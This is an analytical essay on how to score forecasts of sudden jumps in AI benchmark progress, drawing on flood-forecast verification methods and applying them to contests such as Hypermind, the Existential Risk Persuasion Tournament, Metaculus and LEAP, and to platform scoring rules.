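The test covered 414,795 map cells. A single cell would take about 1,000 years to exceed its 100-year level ten times, but about 4,100 of the cells should exceed theirs in an average year. Neighbouring cells flood together, however, so these events are not all independent. To estimate the margin of error, the researchers repeatedly resampled 30-day blocks, keeping all the cells together. The 302 days of data contain only about ten such blocks.

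Google's river model supplies public flood forecasts in more than 80 countries. Its developers count a flood as correctly predicted if the modelled and observed flows cross their thresholds within two days of each other. They set one threshold from modelled flows and the other from observed flows, so this test doesn't penalize a model whose flows are always 20% too high. They tested the model at 5,680 gauges, on rivers and years it had not trained on, but some gauges had too few large floods to calculate a result.

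Very rare events can also make a model look better than it is. *AIFL* (2026) describes another global river model. At most 15% of its warnings were false for floods up to the five-year level, and none were false for rarer floods. But a model that issued one correct warning and missed every other flood would also have no false alarms.

### Why F1 is unsuitable for jump forecasts

Suppose jumps happen on 10 of 100 questions and nobody can tell in advance which ones. A forecaster who warns of a jump every time gets an F1 score of 2 × 10/(100 + 10) = 0.18, while one who never warns gets 0. Always warning scores higher than never warning however rare jumps are, so F1 brings back part of the forecaster's dilemma even though it covers every question.

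More generally, a warning about an event with probability p adds 2p, on average, to the top of the fraction and 1 to the bottom. The warning raises the score if p is more than about half the current F1. The harder an event is to predict, the lower the probability at which a warning raises the score.

Real warnings show a similar pattern. In a test of European flash-flood forecasts for 2022, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) got the best results with a warning threshold of 30–40% probability for two-year events and 10–20% for five-year events. National partners complained about false alarms, so the centre tried a version of the score that penalises them more heavily. With that version, the best threshold for five-year events rose from 10% to 20% at one lead time.

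Warning scores help a service decide when to send an alert, but a proper score is better for judging the probabilities behind it. Services often turn proper scores into skill scores, which measure accuracy relative to a reference forecast. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification* lists random chance, the latest observation and the local climate as common references. The formula is

skill = 1 − (average loss of the forecast / average loss of the reference)

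ECMWF (2022) reports that an earlier version of GloFAS had a median CRPS skill of 0.78 three days ahead and 0.47 ten days ahead, with the latest river flow as the reference forecast. A skill of 0.78 means the forecast's loss is 78% lower than the reference's. Organisers should calculate skill from average losses, as in the formula, because dividing each loss by the reference's loss on the same question would weight questions by their outcomes and make the score improper.

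### What a forecast is worth to someone who must act

People can also judge a forecast by the decisions they make with it. In the cost–loss model, someone can pay a cost C to prevent a loss L that an event would otherwise cause. Paying for protection saves money on average if the event's probability is above C/L. For example, if a company can spend $5 million to avoid losing $100 million in a jump, it should do so when the chance of a jump is above 5%. It would act on a forecast of 10% but not on one of 1%. If jumps happen more than 5% of the time, the 10% forecast saves it money in the long run.

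Taggart describes scores as averages of economic regret, which is how much worse someone does with the forecast than with perfect foresight. The same idea explains the difference between the Brier and log scores. Let c be the cost–loss ratio C/L, and measure regret as a share of L. If a jump comes and the user hasn't protected themselves, the regret is 1 − c. If they paid for protection and no jump comes, it is c. Users act when the forecast p is above c. Averaged over all ratios from 0 to 1, the regret is

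with a jump: ∫ₚ¹ (1 − c) dc = (1 − p)²/2

without a jump: ∫₀ᵖ c dc = p²/2

This is half the Brier score, so the Brier score gives equal weight to users with every cost–loss ratio c. Weighting each ratio by 1/(c(1 − c)) instead gives the log score, which is −ln p if a jump happens and −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't. Under those weights, a user who would act once the chance of a jump reaches 1% counts about 25 times as much as one who would act only once it reaches 50%.

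Only users with ratios between 1% and 10% would act differently on a forecast of 1% than on one of 10%. The break-even frequency is the weighted average of those users' ratios, which is 5.5% with the Brier score's equal weights and 4.0% with the log score's weights. The log score is therefore a better choice if the people relying on the forecasts can prepare for a jump at a small fraction of the loss it would otherwise cause them.

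The value of a forecast also depends on what the user would have done without it. Suppose the company faces 100 questions and knows that jumps happen 10% of the time. Without a forecast, it would protect itself every time, at a cost of $500 million. A forecaster who always says 10% is perfectly calibrated but saves the company nothing. With perfect foresight, the company would protect itself only on the ten questions with a jump, spending $50 million and saving $450 million. If a forecaster's warnings led it to act on 30 questions, including nine of the ten with jumps, it would spend $150 million on protection and lose $100 million from the jump it missed. It would save $250 million, or 56% of what it would save with perfect foresight.

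### Applying the procedure to AI

| Step | Weather and flood services | AI benchmark questions |
|---|---|---|
| Set thresholds | Local percentiles or return periods | Years of progress at the old pace |
| Choose cases | Every day at every station | Every question, with or without a jump |
| Choose a reference | Latest observation or local climate | Extension of the past trend |
| Report several levels | For example, 2-, 5- and 20-year floods | For example, 3, 5½ and 10 years of progress |
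| Estimate uncertainty | Resample blocks of days | Resample whole periods or groups of related questions |

In the running example, the best score would rise from 7 to 25 with three years of progress, to 40 with five and a half, and to 67 with ten. An organiser would publish these levels with the question, then compute a weighted score above each level for every forecaster.

The trend extrapolation replaces the climate record as the reference forecast, so the organiser also has to choose its curve and the years of data in advance. It should be a full probability distribution, with a spread based on how far similar extrapolations missed in the past. If the spread is too narrow, forecasters could beat the reference just by giving wider distributions.

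Skill scores for jumps will look low even for excellent forecasters. If jumps happen 10% of the time and the Jump forecast is exactly right, its skill relative to Trend is only about 6% on the ordinary CRPS and 7% on the version weighted above 40. Most of the loss comes from uncertainty about which year will have a jump, and knowing how often jumps happen doesn't remove that uncertainty.

AI forecasters face a similar double penalty. Someone might expect a breakthrough in mathematics but predict it on the wrong benchmark, or a few months early. By analogy with the rain study, an organiser could add a question about the largest gain on any of several mathematics benchmarks, or about a longer period. Forecasters would then get credit for being roughly right, while the narrower questions would still show who got the details right.

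If an AI model forecasts by giving a sample of possible outcomes, the sample has to be large enough to check the calibration of the tail. Allen, Bhend and colleagues advise checking it only when at least about ten simulated outcomes are likely to exceed the threshold. For a jump with a 10% chance, that means about 100 outcomes per question.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Flood researchers collected 1,327 events in two years. If each AI question had a 10% chance of a jump, collecting that many jumps would take about 13,000 questions, and many of the jumps would probably share a cause. Resampling whole years would give a realistic margin of error, but it would be very wide with only three or four years of forecasts.

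Services can also study a single event in detail. PreventionWeb's *European flood awareness system* describes a review of the accuracy, clarity and timing of the 17 notifications that EFAS sent during the floods in northern Germany in winter 2023–24. A similar review after an AI jump could show who saw it coming and why. But because of the forecaster's dilemma, it couldn't establish who forecasts jumps best.

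The climate changes slowly enough that decades of records remain useful, but the pace of AI progress can double within a few years. The Trend forecast gives about a 1 in 120 chance of a score of 25 or more. If the pace doubles, that chance rises to about 1 in 9 without any jump. Organisers therefore have to update the trend before each round of questions, and even then ordinary acceleration may be enough to pass the lowest threshold.

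A river gauge can measure the same river for decades, but a benchmark can't record large jumps once scores get too close to the maximum. In the example, five and a half years of progress is 33 points, so a jump of that size is impossible once the best score passes 67. Organisers then have to switch to a harder benchmark, which may have only a year or two of results from which to estimate a trend.

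Pooling data is also harder for AI, because most benchmarks have too short a history for anyone to know which ones behave alike. Wessel and colleagues could group stations with similar wind records before training their models. Measuring every jump in years of progress would put the AI results on a common scale but wouldn't make them independent. An error in estimating one benchmark's past pace would also change the size of every jump measured on it.

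## How have real forecasts of AI progress scored?

The running example is close to a real case. In August 2021, the forecasting platform Hypermind opened a contest on four AI benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems without multiple-choice answers. The best AI system at the time scored 6.9% on it. The forecasters' combined median forecast for the best score on 30 June 2022 was 12.7%, and the actual best score on that date was 50.3%.

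### The MATH forecasts

The results on MATH and MMLU both lay far out in the upper tail of the combined forecasts. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams, the median forecast was 57.1% and the best score was about 68%. The other two results were less surprising. Progress was somewhat faster than the median forecast at recognising actions in videos and somewhat slower at classifying deliberately distorted images, but forecasters had given both results some probability.

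Hypermind's limit on how wide a forecast could be doesn't explain the miss on MATH. The contest's organiser also paid a group of forecasters with a good track record, who could report any distribution. The actual 2022 score, 50.3%, was at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026.

This was a jump, since the score rose by 43 points when forecasters expected about six. That is about seven years of progress at the expected pace in one year. The rise came from a single Google model, Minerva, and Google published its result on the day the question resolved. If Google had waited one more day, the answer would have been about 7%. In the running example, Trend would then have beaten Jump by 0.105 under the log score, instead of losing by 23.5.

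A jump of this size had some precedent. The best score on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the benchmark's release.

The log score would have separated the MATH forecasters more clearly than the other basic scores. In the running example, if the outcome is 50, moving 1% of Trend's probability to the range from 40 to 100 cuts its log loss by about 70% but lowers its CRPS only from 34.2 to 33.5.

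Forecasts for the following year were better. By June 2023, the best MATH score was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of the organiser's July 2022 forecast, and the MMLU result was at the 66th percentile. Metaculus's combined forecast was similar but did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH, with a narrow distribution that contained the result, but the MMLU result was again far outside their distribution. The best MATH score rose 19 points that year, three times the pace forecasters had expected in 2021 but less than half the previous year's gain. The second year therefore looks like a faster trend, which forecasters could allow for once they had seen the first year's jump.

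### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 domain experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* describes four AI outcomes that surprised both groups: gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025, and the scores AI reached on MATH, MMLU and the reading-comprehension test QuALITY. The table treats each outcome as a yes-or-no question about whether AI would achieve it.

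| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Brier loss, superforecasters | Brier loss, experts | Log loss, superforecasters | Log loss, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 0.823 | 0.618 | 2.38 | 1.54 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 0.861 | 0.563 | 2.63 | 1.39 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 0.638 | 0.319 | 1.60 | 0.83 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 0.955 | 0.835 | 3.77 | 2.45 |

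The experts scored better than the superforecasters on every question under both the Brier and log scores. Their lead on the olympiad question was their smallest under the Brier score (0.12) but their largest under the log score (1.32). The reverse was true for QuALITY, where they had their largest Brier lead (0.32) and smallest log lead (0.77). The experts' probability of an olympiad medal was nearly four times the superforecasters', but only six percentage points higher.

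The misses on MATH and MMLU mostly reflect a faster trend. Minerva's result came out while the tournament was running, and participants could revise their forecasts until October, but some were slow to account for it. In the first round, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the 2024 MATH score was 55%, barely above Minerva's score. They later raised their forecasts, but not by enough.

The olympiad is harder to classify because a yes-or-no question has no trend line. Even a system that improves steadily will cross the gold-medal threshold on one particular day.

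### Why the four surprises are not a fair test

These four questions stand out because of how they turned out, and selecting questions by outcome recreates the forecaster's dilemma. Someone who gave a 60% chance to every dramatic development in the tournament would have had an average Brier score of 0.16 on these four, compared with 0.58 for the experts and 0.82 for the superforecasters. But that person would also have received a penalty of 0.36 for every dramatic development that didn't happen.

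The thresholds have the same problem. On the benchmark questions, the probabilities in the table refer to the scores that AI actually reached, so the outcome set the threshold. Computing the CRPS from each forecaster's full distribution would avoid this.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had known answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Across all 38, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

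Worse forecasts on other topics seem to have cancelled out the experts' advantage on AI. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. The comparison includes experts only on questions in their own fields, so the AI and climate experts may have been different people. But in both fields, the experts expected more change than the superforecasters did.

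A rough calculation supports this explanation. If the experts' only other error had been to give 8.6% instead of 2.3% to 34 events that didn't happen, they would have lost a total of 0.23 points under the Brier score, less than the 0.94 they gained on the four AI questions. That loss is too small to produce a tie, so the experts probably had some larger misses, as on climate technology.

Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the many questions about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. A no-change rule would have done badly on the AI benchmarks, but four bad results out of 38 have little effect on the overall score. Taking the median of all participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard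 deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend rule.

To find out who forecasts AI best, an analyst could score every AI question in the tournament, including those with unsurprising answers. This would avoid selecting questions by outcome, but there would be few of them, and their outcomes would be related because better language models probably improved performance on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY together.

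### Metaculus' record on AI

In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) examined 69 resolved questions from a contest with prize money and found that forecasters had no overall tendency to expect too much or too little. They underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers, and these errors offset each other in the average.

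The forecasts were also less accurate than usual for the site. Metaculus measures log scores against a baseline forecast that spreads probability evenly over the permitted range, so a negative loss means a forecast did better than the baseline. The average loss was −0.70 in the AI contest, compared with −2.17 for all numerical questions on the site. About 30% of the AI forecasts did no better than the baseline. Prieto suggests that the questions may have been harder or attracted less careful forecasts.

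Some of the distributions were too narrow. When a forecast was too high, the outcome was more likely to fall below the forecast's 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. A calibrated forecaster would see four times as many outcomes between the 10th and 50th percentiles as below the 10th.

Overconfidence also explains a difference between Metaculus' two ways of combining forecasts. The Community Prediction summarises what users think. The Metaculus Prediction was the site's own formula, which also made the combined forecast more confident. On numerical AI questions resolved by 2023, their losses were:

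| | Community Prediction | Metaculus Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| CRPS, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 0.096 | 0.103 |
| Log score | −0.97 | −0.84 |

The Community Prediction was better under both scores. Metaculus' staff considered the two forecasts roughly equal on the CRPS but saw a clearer gap on the log score. On the AI questions with the worst results, users were already overconfident, and the formula made this worse. Slightly narrowing a forecast that has badly missed hardly changes its CRPS, but its log loss can rise without limit.

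The two scores differ even when a forecast is centred correctly. If a bell curve is a quarter too narrow, its expected CRPS is only about 2% higher than the correct curve's. Its expected log loss rises by 0.10, close to Jump's penalty in a year without a jump. A contest scored with the CRPS therefore gives forecasters little reason to correct mild overconfidence.

### Forecasts for 2025

More recent forecasts of benchmark scores have been more accurate. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey of 421 people that ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Most respondents followed AI closely and expected human-level systems soon. Epoch AI later compared their forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results.

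| Quantity | Value when asked | Median forecast | Result | Share of 80% intervals containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
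| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |

The last column should be close to 80%. The benchmark intervals were about right overall, while the revenue intervals were much too narrow or too low. Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% after publication, so the 86% may refer to the lower figure.

The median forecast for FrontierMath was accurate partly by luck. Midway through the survey, OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model that raised the best score from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast was about 30% below the final result among people who answered before the announcement, and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards. An analyst should score the two groups separately, because the early respondents had to foresee the jump, while the later ones only had to judge what would follow it. Otherwise, the later respondents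 could seem more skilled just because they answered after the announcement.

Expecting another leap after o3 was a mistake in 2025. A small prediction market, *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*, at one point put 59% on a score of 50% or more and only 12% on the range from 40% to 45%, where the result fell. That is a log loss of 2.1, worse than the 1.8 from giving each of the market's six ranges the same probability.

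The revenue forecasts missed by a large margin, but revenue didn't jump in the sense used here. Many respondents extrapolated from past growth of two to three times a year. The survey's starting figure was out of date. Combined revenue was actually about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024, and it grew 4.8-fold in 2025. At the old pace, that growth would have taken 1.4 to 2.3 years. The median forecast was too low by $14.4 billion, or slightly less than one doubling. A CRPS measured in doublings would suit this question.

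The survey also directly tests whether people who expect rapid change forecast better. Respondents who thought human-level AI would arrive by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the others. Their forecasts were slightly less accurate on average, but the difference was well within what chance could produce (p = 0.39).

### The FrontierMath surprise of 2026

FrontierMath soon produced a much larger surprise. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly asks several hundred experts, superforecasters and members of the public for forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert expected a FrontierMath score of 75% by 2030, while the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of the experts had a median forecast of 90% or more.

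Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the best score had reached 94% by September 2026. Todd was more optimistic than most other LEAP panellists, but had forecast only 32% for the end of 2026.

Whether this was a jump depends on the scale and on where the trend starts. In percentage points, the gain in the first nine months of 2026 was more than three times the gain in all of 2025. But benchmark scores tend to rise slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again near 100%. A common way to allow for this is to use log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of problems solved to problems not solved. On that scale, going from 2% to 4% counts the same as going from 96% to 98%.

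| Period | Score | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| o3's announcement, December 2024 | 2% to 25% | 2.8 |
| Rest of the period to the end of 2025 | 25% to 41% | 0.7 |
| January to September 2026 | 41% to 94% | 3.1 |

The monthly pace in 2026 was about six times that of 2025 if measurement starts just after o3 (about four times using Epoch AI's own, lower measurement of o3), but only about 20% faster if it starts just before o3. Whether a forecaster would call 2026 a jump or roughly the continuation of a trend therefore depends on whether they treated o3 as a one-off or as typical of the new pace.

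According to Epoch AI, models had collectively solved 57% of the problems at least once by October 2025, which suggested that scores could rise well above 41%. But Epoch thought that the models of the time probably could not solve about 20% of the problems, even allowing for faulty questions.

Before o3's announcement, the prediction market *By when will AI score >= 80% on FrontierMath* gave a 15% chance to 2026, the year AI reached that score, and its highest probability to 2028. By July 2025, it gave 2026 a 41% chance, the highest of any year, which reduced its log loss from 1.9 to 0.9.

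It is hard to tell from LEAP's forecasts who allowed for a jump, because the panel collects only the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and a 10% chance of a jump would lie above all three. The percentiles can still show who was closer. If AI scores at least as high in 2030 as it already has, a forecaster who was certain the 2030 score would be 75% will have a CRPS of at least 19 points, and one who was certain it would be 50% will have at least 44.

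In early 2025, it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or return to the old pace. Todd attributes some earlier underestimates to often choosing a number about halfway between the two. A full forecast of this uncertainty would have had two humps. The log score gives forecasters a reason to report both. The CRPS penalizes a single hump in the middle less than the log score does, as in Du's example, and a question that accepts only one number can't record both possibilities.

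At least one bold forecast was too high. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 came at about 65% of the pace in their own scenario of very fast AI development. They later raised the figure to about 75%. In raw units, the CRPS would penalise overestimating growth like this more than underestimating it by the same number of doublings, but it would penalise both equally if growth were measured in doublings.

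### A famous open problem

The biggest surprise of 2026 was in research mathematics. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents a 2024 survey of people who had published at leading AI conferences. Todd reports that their median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054. VentureBeat reports that respondents to the 2023 survey in the same series put it 27 years away, or about 2050.

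On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI model Claude. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) describes the formal version, which is 17 million lines of code that a computer can check step by step. The Riemann hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and at the start of 2026 mathematicians had solved only one of them.

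Scoring the survey takes more than a median date. Respondents gave pairs of years and probabilities, and analysts have to fit a full distribution to each response, as Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*. The choice of distribution can matter more than the median. The table compares two forecasters with the same median, 2054. One gives a solution the same chance each year if it hasn't happened yet. The other's forecast is a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten years.

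| Forecast made at the end of 2024 | Chance of a solution by the end of 2026 | Log loss on that yes-or-no question | CRPS in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same chance every year | 4.5% | 3.1 | 20 |
| Bell curve | 0.26% | 6.0 | 22 |

Both forecasters were off by about two decades as measured by the CRPS. Their log scores differ because one gave an early solution a much higher probability than the other, even though their medians were identical.

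LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked a similar question in August and September 2025, soon after the olympiad medals. The median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers, so no scoring rule could separate the groups by much. If the proof counts, the 10% forecast for 2027 has a Brier loss of 0.81 and a log loss of 2.30, compared with 0.86 and 2.66 for Todd's forecast of 7%.

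The experts disagreed far more with one another. A quarter of them gave at least 50% by 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less. Those who gave low probabilities often pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. At that rate, the chance of anyone solving one of the remaining six by the end of 2027 was about 8%, lower than the median expert's 10% for AI alone. Those who gave high probabilities cited the olympiad medals and rapid progress on FrontierMath.

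The proof came decades before the median date forecast in 2024, so it was a jump for people who made their forecasts then. By autumn 2026 it looked more like the next step in a very steep trend. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) describes how AI went from olympiad gold in mid-2025 to helping solve dozens of open problems within a few months of 2026. *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) lists an Erdős conjecture about distances between points and two versions of the Navier–Stokes problem before the Riemann hypothesis. In October, OpenAI announced many results, including a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. One mathematician quoted in *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) had thought of that weaker form as "complete science fiction".

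The proof and the FrontierMath score are not independent tests of who foresaw fast progress, because anyone who underestimated AI's mathematical ability was likely to get both questions wrong. Todd gave the Millennium question only 7% partly because Todd didn't expect AI to master FrontierMath so soon.

Low probabilities had scored well until then. On Metaculus, clearthis and Caracoa's *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, which had a deadline of July 2025, drew a combined forecast of 1%. No solution came in time, so that forecast had a log loss of 0.01, compared with 0.105 for a 10% forecast. If the site had asked the same question for each of the next three half-years and both forecasts had stayed the same, the 1% forecaster would have led by 0.29 after three questions without a solution, then fallen behind by about 2.0 overall when the proof came.

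Some forecasters may still score well for reasons unrelated to their view of AI. Many of LEAP's low forecasts rested on the prize's rules, which require at least two years between publication and an award. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) also covers the Millennium problems, but its terms are even stricter, because the AI must work independently and a peer-reviewed journal must publish the proof. Alpöge guided Claude's work, so the proof may not count. The question's 17 forecasters had a median date of December 2035 and gave a 26.5% chance to a date before 2030. If the question stays open, those who expected a long wait could still get the better score, even though AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in 2026.

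## Do forecasting platforms and contests pass the incentive on?

Forecasters can get credit for expecting a jump only if they can enter that belief on the platform. On some questions in Hypermind's contest on AI benchmarks, the site limited how wide a forecast could be. One participant would probably have given high MATH scores more weight if Hypermind had accepted a mixture of several curves, as Metaculus does. But they thought the actual score would very likely still have been above their 95th percentile.

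Suppose someone believes the Jump forecast but has to enter a single bell curve centred on 13. The curve needs a standard deviation of 21 to give scores of 40 or more a 10% chance, and this puts more than a quarter of its probability below zero, where scores are impossible. In years without a jump, its expected log loss is 0.97 higher than Trend's, about nine times the 0.105 that a separate hump adds. A limit on width could rule out even this curve.

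### Jumps that five percentiles miss

Some researchers ask forecasters for a few percentiles instead of a full distribution. Merrill and colleagues asked for five. The table shows the right answers for those five percentiles in the running example for three forecasters, who give a jump almost no chance, a 5% chance and a 10% chance, respectively.

| Percentile | Trend | Hump of 5% | Jump (hump of 10%) |
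|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 6.6 | 6.7 | 6.9 |
| 25th | 9.6 | 9.8 | 10.1 |
| 50th | 13.0 | 13.3 | 13.7 |
| 75th | 16.4 | 17.0 | 17.8 |
| 90th | 19.4 | 21.1 | 40 |

A 5% chance of a jump raises the 90th percentile by less than two points, which looks like slightly more uncertainty about ordinary progress. The five answers would be the same if the 5% lay between 90 and 100 instead of between 40 and 100. At 10%, the hump just reaches the 90th percentile, which rises from 28 for someone who gives the jump 9.9% to 41 for someone who gives it 10.1%.

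The forecaster who gives a jump a 5% probability therefore gets almost no credit when one happens. If the outcome is 50, the loss on the 90th percentile is 27.5 for Trend, 26.0 for the 5% forecaster and 9.0 for Jump.

Asking for the 99th percentile as well would fix this. That percentile is 25 for Trend and 88 for the 5% forecaster, who has the lower average loss on it if jumps happen more than about 1.4% of the time. Platforms could also divide the range into bins and ask for the probability of each. *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) describes this format as common in forecasting tournaments. A bin for scores of 40 or more would show the 5% directly.

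The choice of percentiles will soon matter for ForecastBench, which has relied on yes-or-no questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* lists quantile questions, which ask for percentiles, among the changes planned for autumn 2026, but doesn't specify the percentiles or the scoring rule. If the institute stops at the 90th percentile, as its researchers did in earlier tests, AI models will get little credit for anticipating a jump that they consider less than 10% likely.

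### How Metaculus scores a jump

Metaculus now reports two versions of the log score. The baseline score subtracts the log score of an even spread of probability from the forecaster's own, and the peer score subtracts the average log score of the other people who answered the question. Neither subtraction changes which report is best, because the amount subtracted doesn't depend on the forecaster's own report.

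Metaculus preferred the log score to the Brier score because the log score is more sensitive to probabilities below 10% or above 90%, and Metaculus particularly wants to forecast rare events with large consequences. It also considered scores that give credit for near misses, but its users were split when surveyed, so it kept the local score, which gives no such credit.

A numeric forecast on Metaculus consists of 201 points on the cumulative distribution, which divide the range into 200 bins. According to its developer documentation, each bin must contain at least 0.005% and normally at most 20% of the probability. The upper limit for AI forecasters used to be 59%, but *Spring AI Forecasting Benchmark is Starting* announced that it would fall to 20%, the limit that already applied to people.

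The minimums add up to 1% of the probability across the whole range. If the range in the running example is 0 to 100, everyone has to give at least 0.6% to scores between 40 and 100. Trend's log loss at 50 then falls from 29.9 to 9.2, and the break-even frequency between Trend and Jump rises to about 3.5%. Unlike FluSight's limit on losses, this minimum gives forecasters no reason to leave out a small hump, because nobody can leave the region empty. However, someone who believes a jump has only a 0.1% chance has to overstate it.

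Questions can also have an open upper bound, which means the outcome may lie above the range. If it does, Metaculus scores only the total probability that the forecast put above the bound, as it would for a yes-or-no question about whether the value would exceed the bound. That probability must be at least 0.1%. The table gives the log losses for an outcome of 50, with the range ending at either 100 or 40.

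| Range of the question | Trend | Jump, hump from 40 to 100 | Jump, hump from 60 to 100 | Break-even, Trend and original Jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100 | 9.2 | 6.3 | 9.2 | 3.5% |
| 0 to 40, open above | 6.9 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.2% |

Losses are comparable only within a row, because the first row uses densities and the second uses probabilities. If the range ends at 40, jumps to 41 and 100 give the same loss, so a forecaster who expected a jump gets full credit even if they were wrong about its size. If the range ends at 100, the forecaster whose hump starts at 60 gets no credit for an outcome of 50. The censored likelihood does the opposite of an open bound at 40, because it distinguishes jumps by size and treats all ordinary outcomes alike.

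The bound also affects how a forecast scores against the baseline. In an older version of Metaculus' scoring guide, the baseline forecast assigns 5% probability to outcomes above an open upper bound. When a jump lands there, forecasters beat the baseline only if they gave those outcomes more than 5%.

A very high upper bound also causes problems for quantities such as task length. If the range runs evenly from 0 to 10,000 hours, each bin is 50 hours wide. A forecaster who is almost sure the answer is below 50 hours can put only 20% there and has to spread the other 80% over much longer tasks. Asking for the number of doublings instead would avoid this.

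There is some evidence that avoiding extreme probabilities improves scores under these rules. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports a survey of people who built AI forecasters for the autumn 2025 contest. Among the winners, setting a maximum and minimum for the AI's forecasts had the strongest correlation with success of any practice (0.48), but the paper reports no experiment that would show cause and effect.

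### An improper rule on Good Judgment Open

Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, which is proper, but Sempere and Lawsen (2021) prove in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that the way the site averaged scores over time made the overall rule improper. The site averaged each forecaster's daily scores up to the day the question closed. A question about whether something will happen within a year closes early if it happens but runs for the full year if it doesn't, so early forecasts make up a much larger share of the average when the event happens soon.

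In their example, an event has a 10% chance of happening in two weeks. If it doesn't happen then, it never will, but the question stays open for a year. A forecaster reports p for the first two weeks and 0 after that. The expected loss is

0.1(1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52)p²

This is lowest when p = 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 2/52), or 74%. The distortion can be even larger for less likely events. If an event has a 1% chance of happening on the first day of a two-year question, and none after that, the best first-day report is 88%. (Sempere and Lawsen put it at 99.86%, apparently because of a slip in applying their own formula.)

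An AI jump could usually come on any day. Suppose it has a 10% chance of happening during the year, with every day equally likely. Each day's forecast counts for 1/k of the average score if the jump comes on day k, and for 1/365 if it never comes. The forecast with the best expected score is then 42% on the first day, 22% after a month and 7% at mid-year, while the honest forecasts on those days are 10%, 9% and 5%. Forecasters therefore have a reason to exaggerate the chance of a jump, most of all at the start.

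Sempere and Lawsen propose dividing by the question's planned length even if it closes early, so that every day counts equally. In the two-week example, the first term becomes 0.1 × (2/52)(1 − p)², and the best report is 10% again. Metaculus does the same by scoring the days between an early answer and the planned closing date as zero. As a result, people who correctly predict an early jump get surprisingly small scores, as the site's guide explains.

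Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew about the problem. It had raised the issue during a US government forecasting tournament, but other participants voted against a correction. Its professional superforecasters use a separate platform with a proper scoring rule. It is unclear whether the public site has changed. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) describes another platform, built by the same software company, that ranked forecasters by their Brier scores relative to the crowd's. That comparison wouldn't fix the problem, because subtracting the crowd's score doesn't change which report is best for the forecaster. The RAND Forecasting Initiative has since closed.

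Forecasters who choose their own questions also have a reason to avoid questions about jumps. Someone with an average Brier score of 0.05 should expect to worsen that average by answering any question with a true probability between about 5% and 95%, even if they know the probability exactly. For a jump with a 10% chance, the expected score is 0.09 even with a perfect forecast. Metaculus avoids this problem in tournaments by adding up peer scores, so forecasters gain from answering any question on which they expect to beat the others.

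### Prizes for the top ranks

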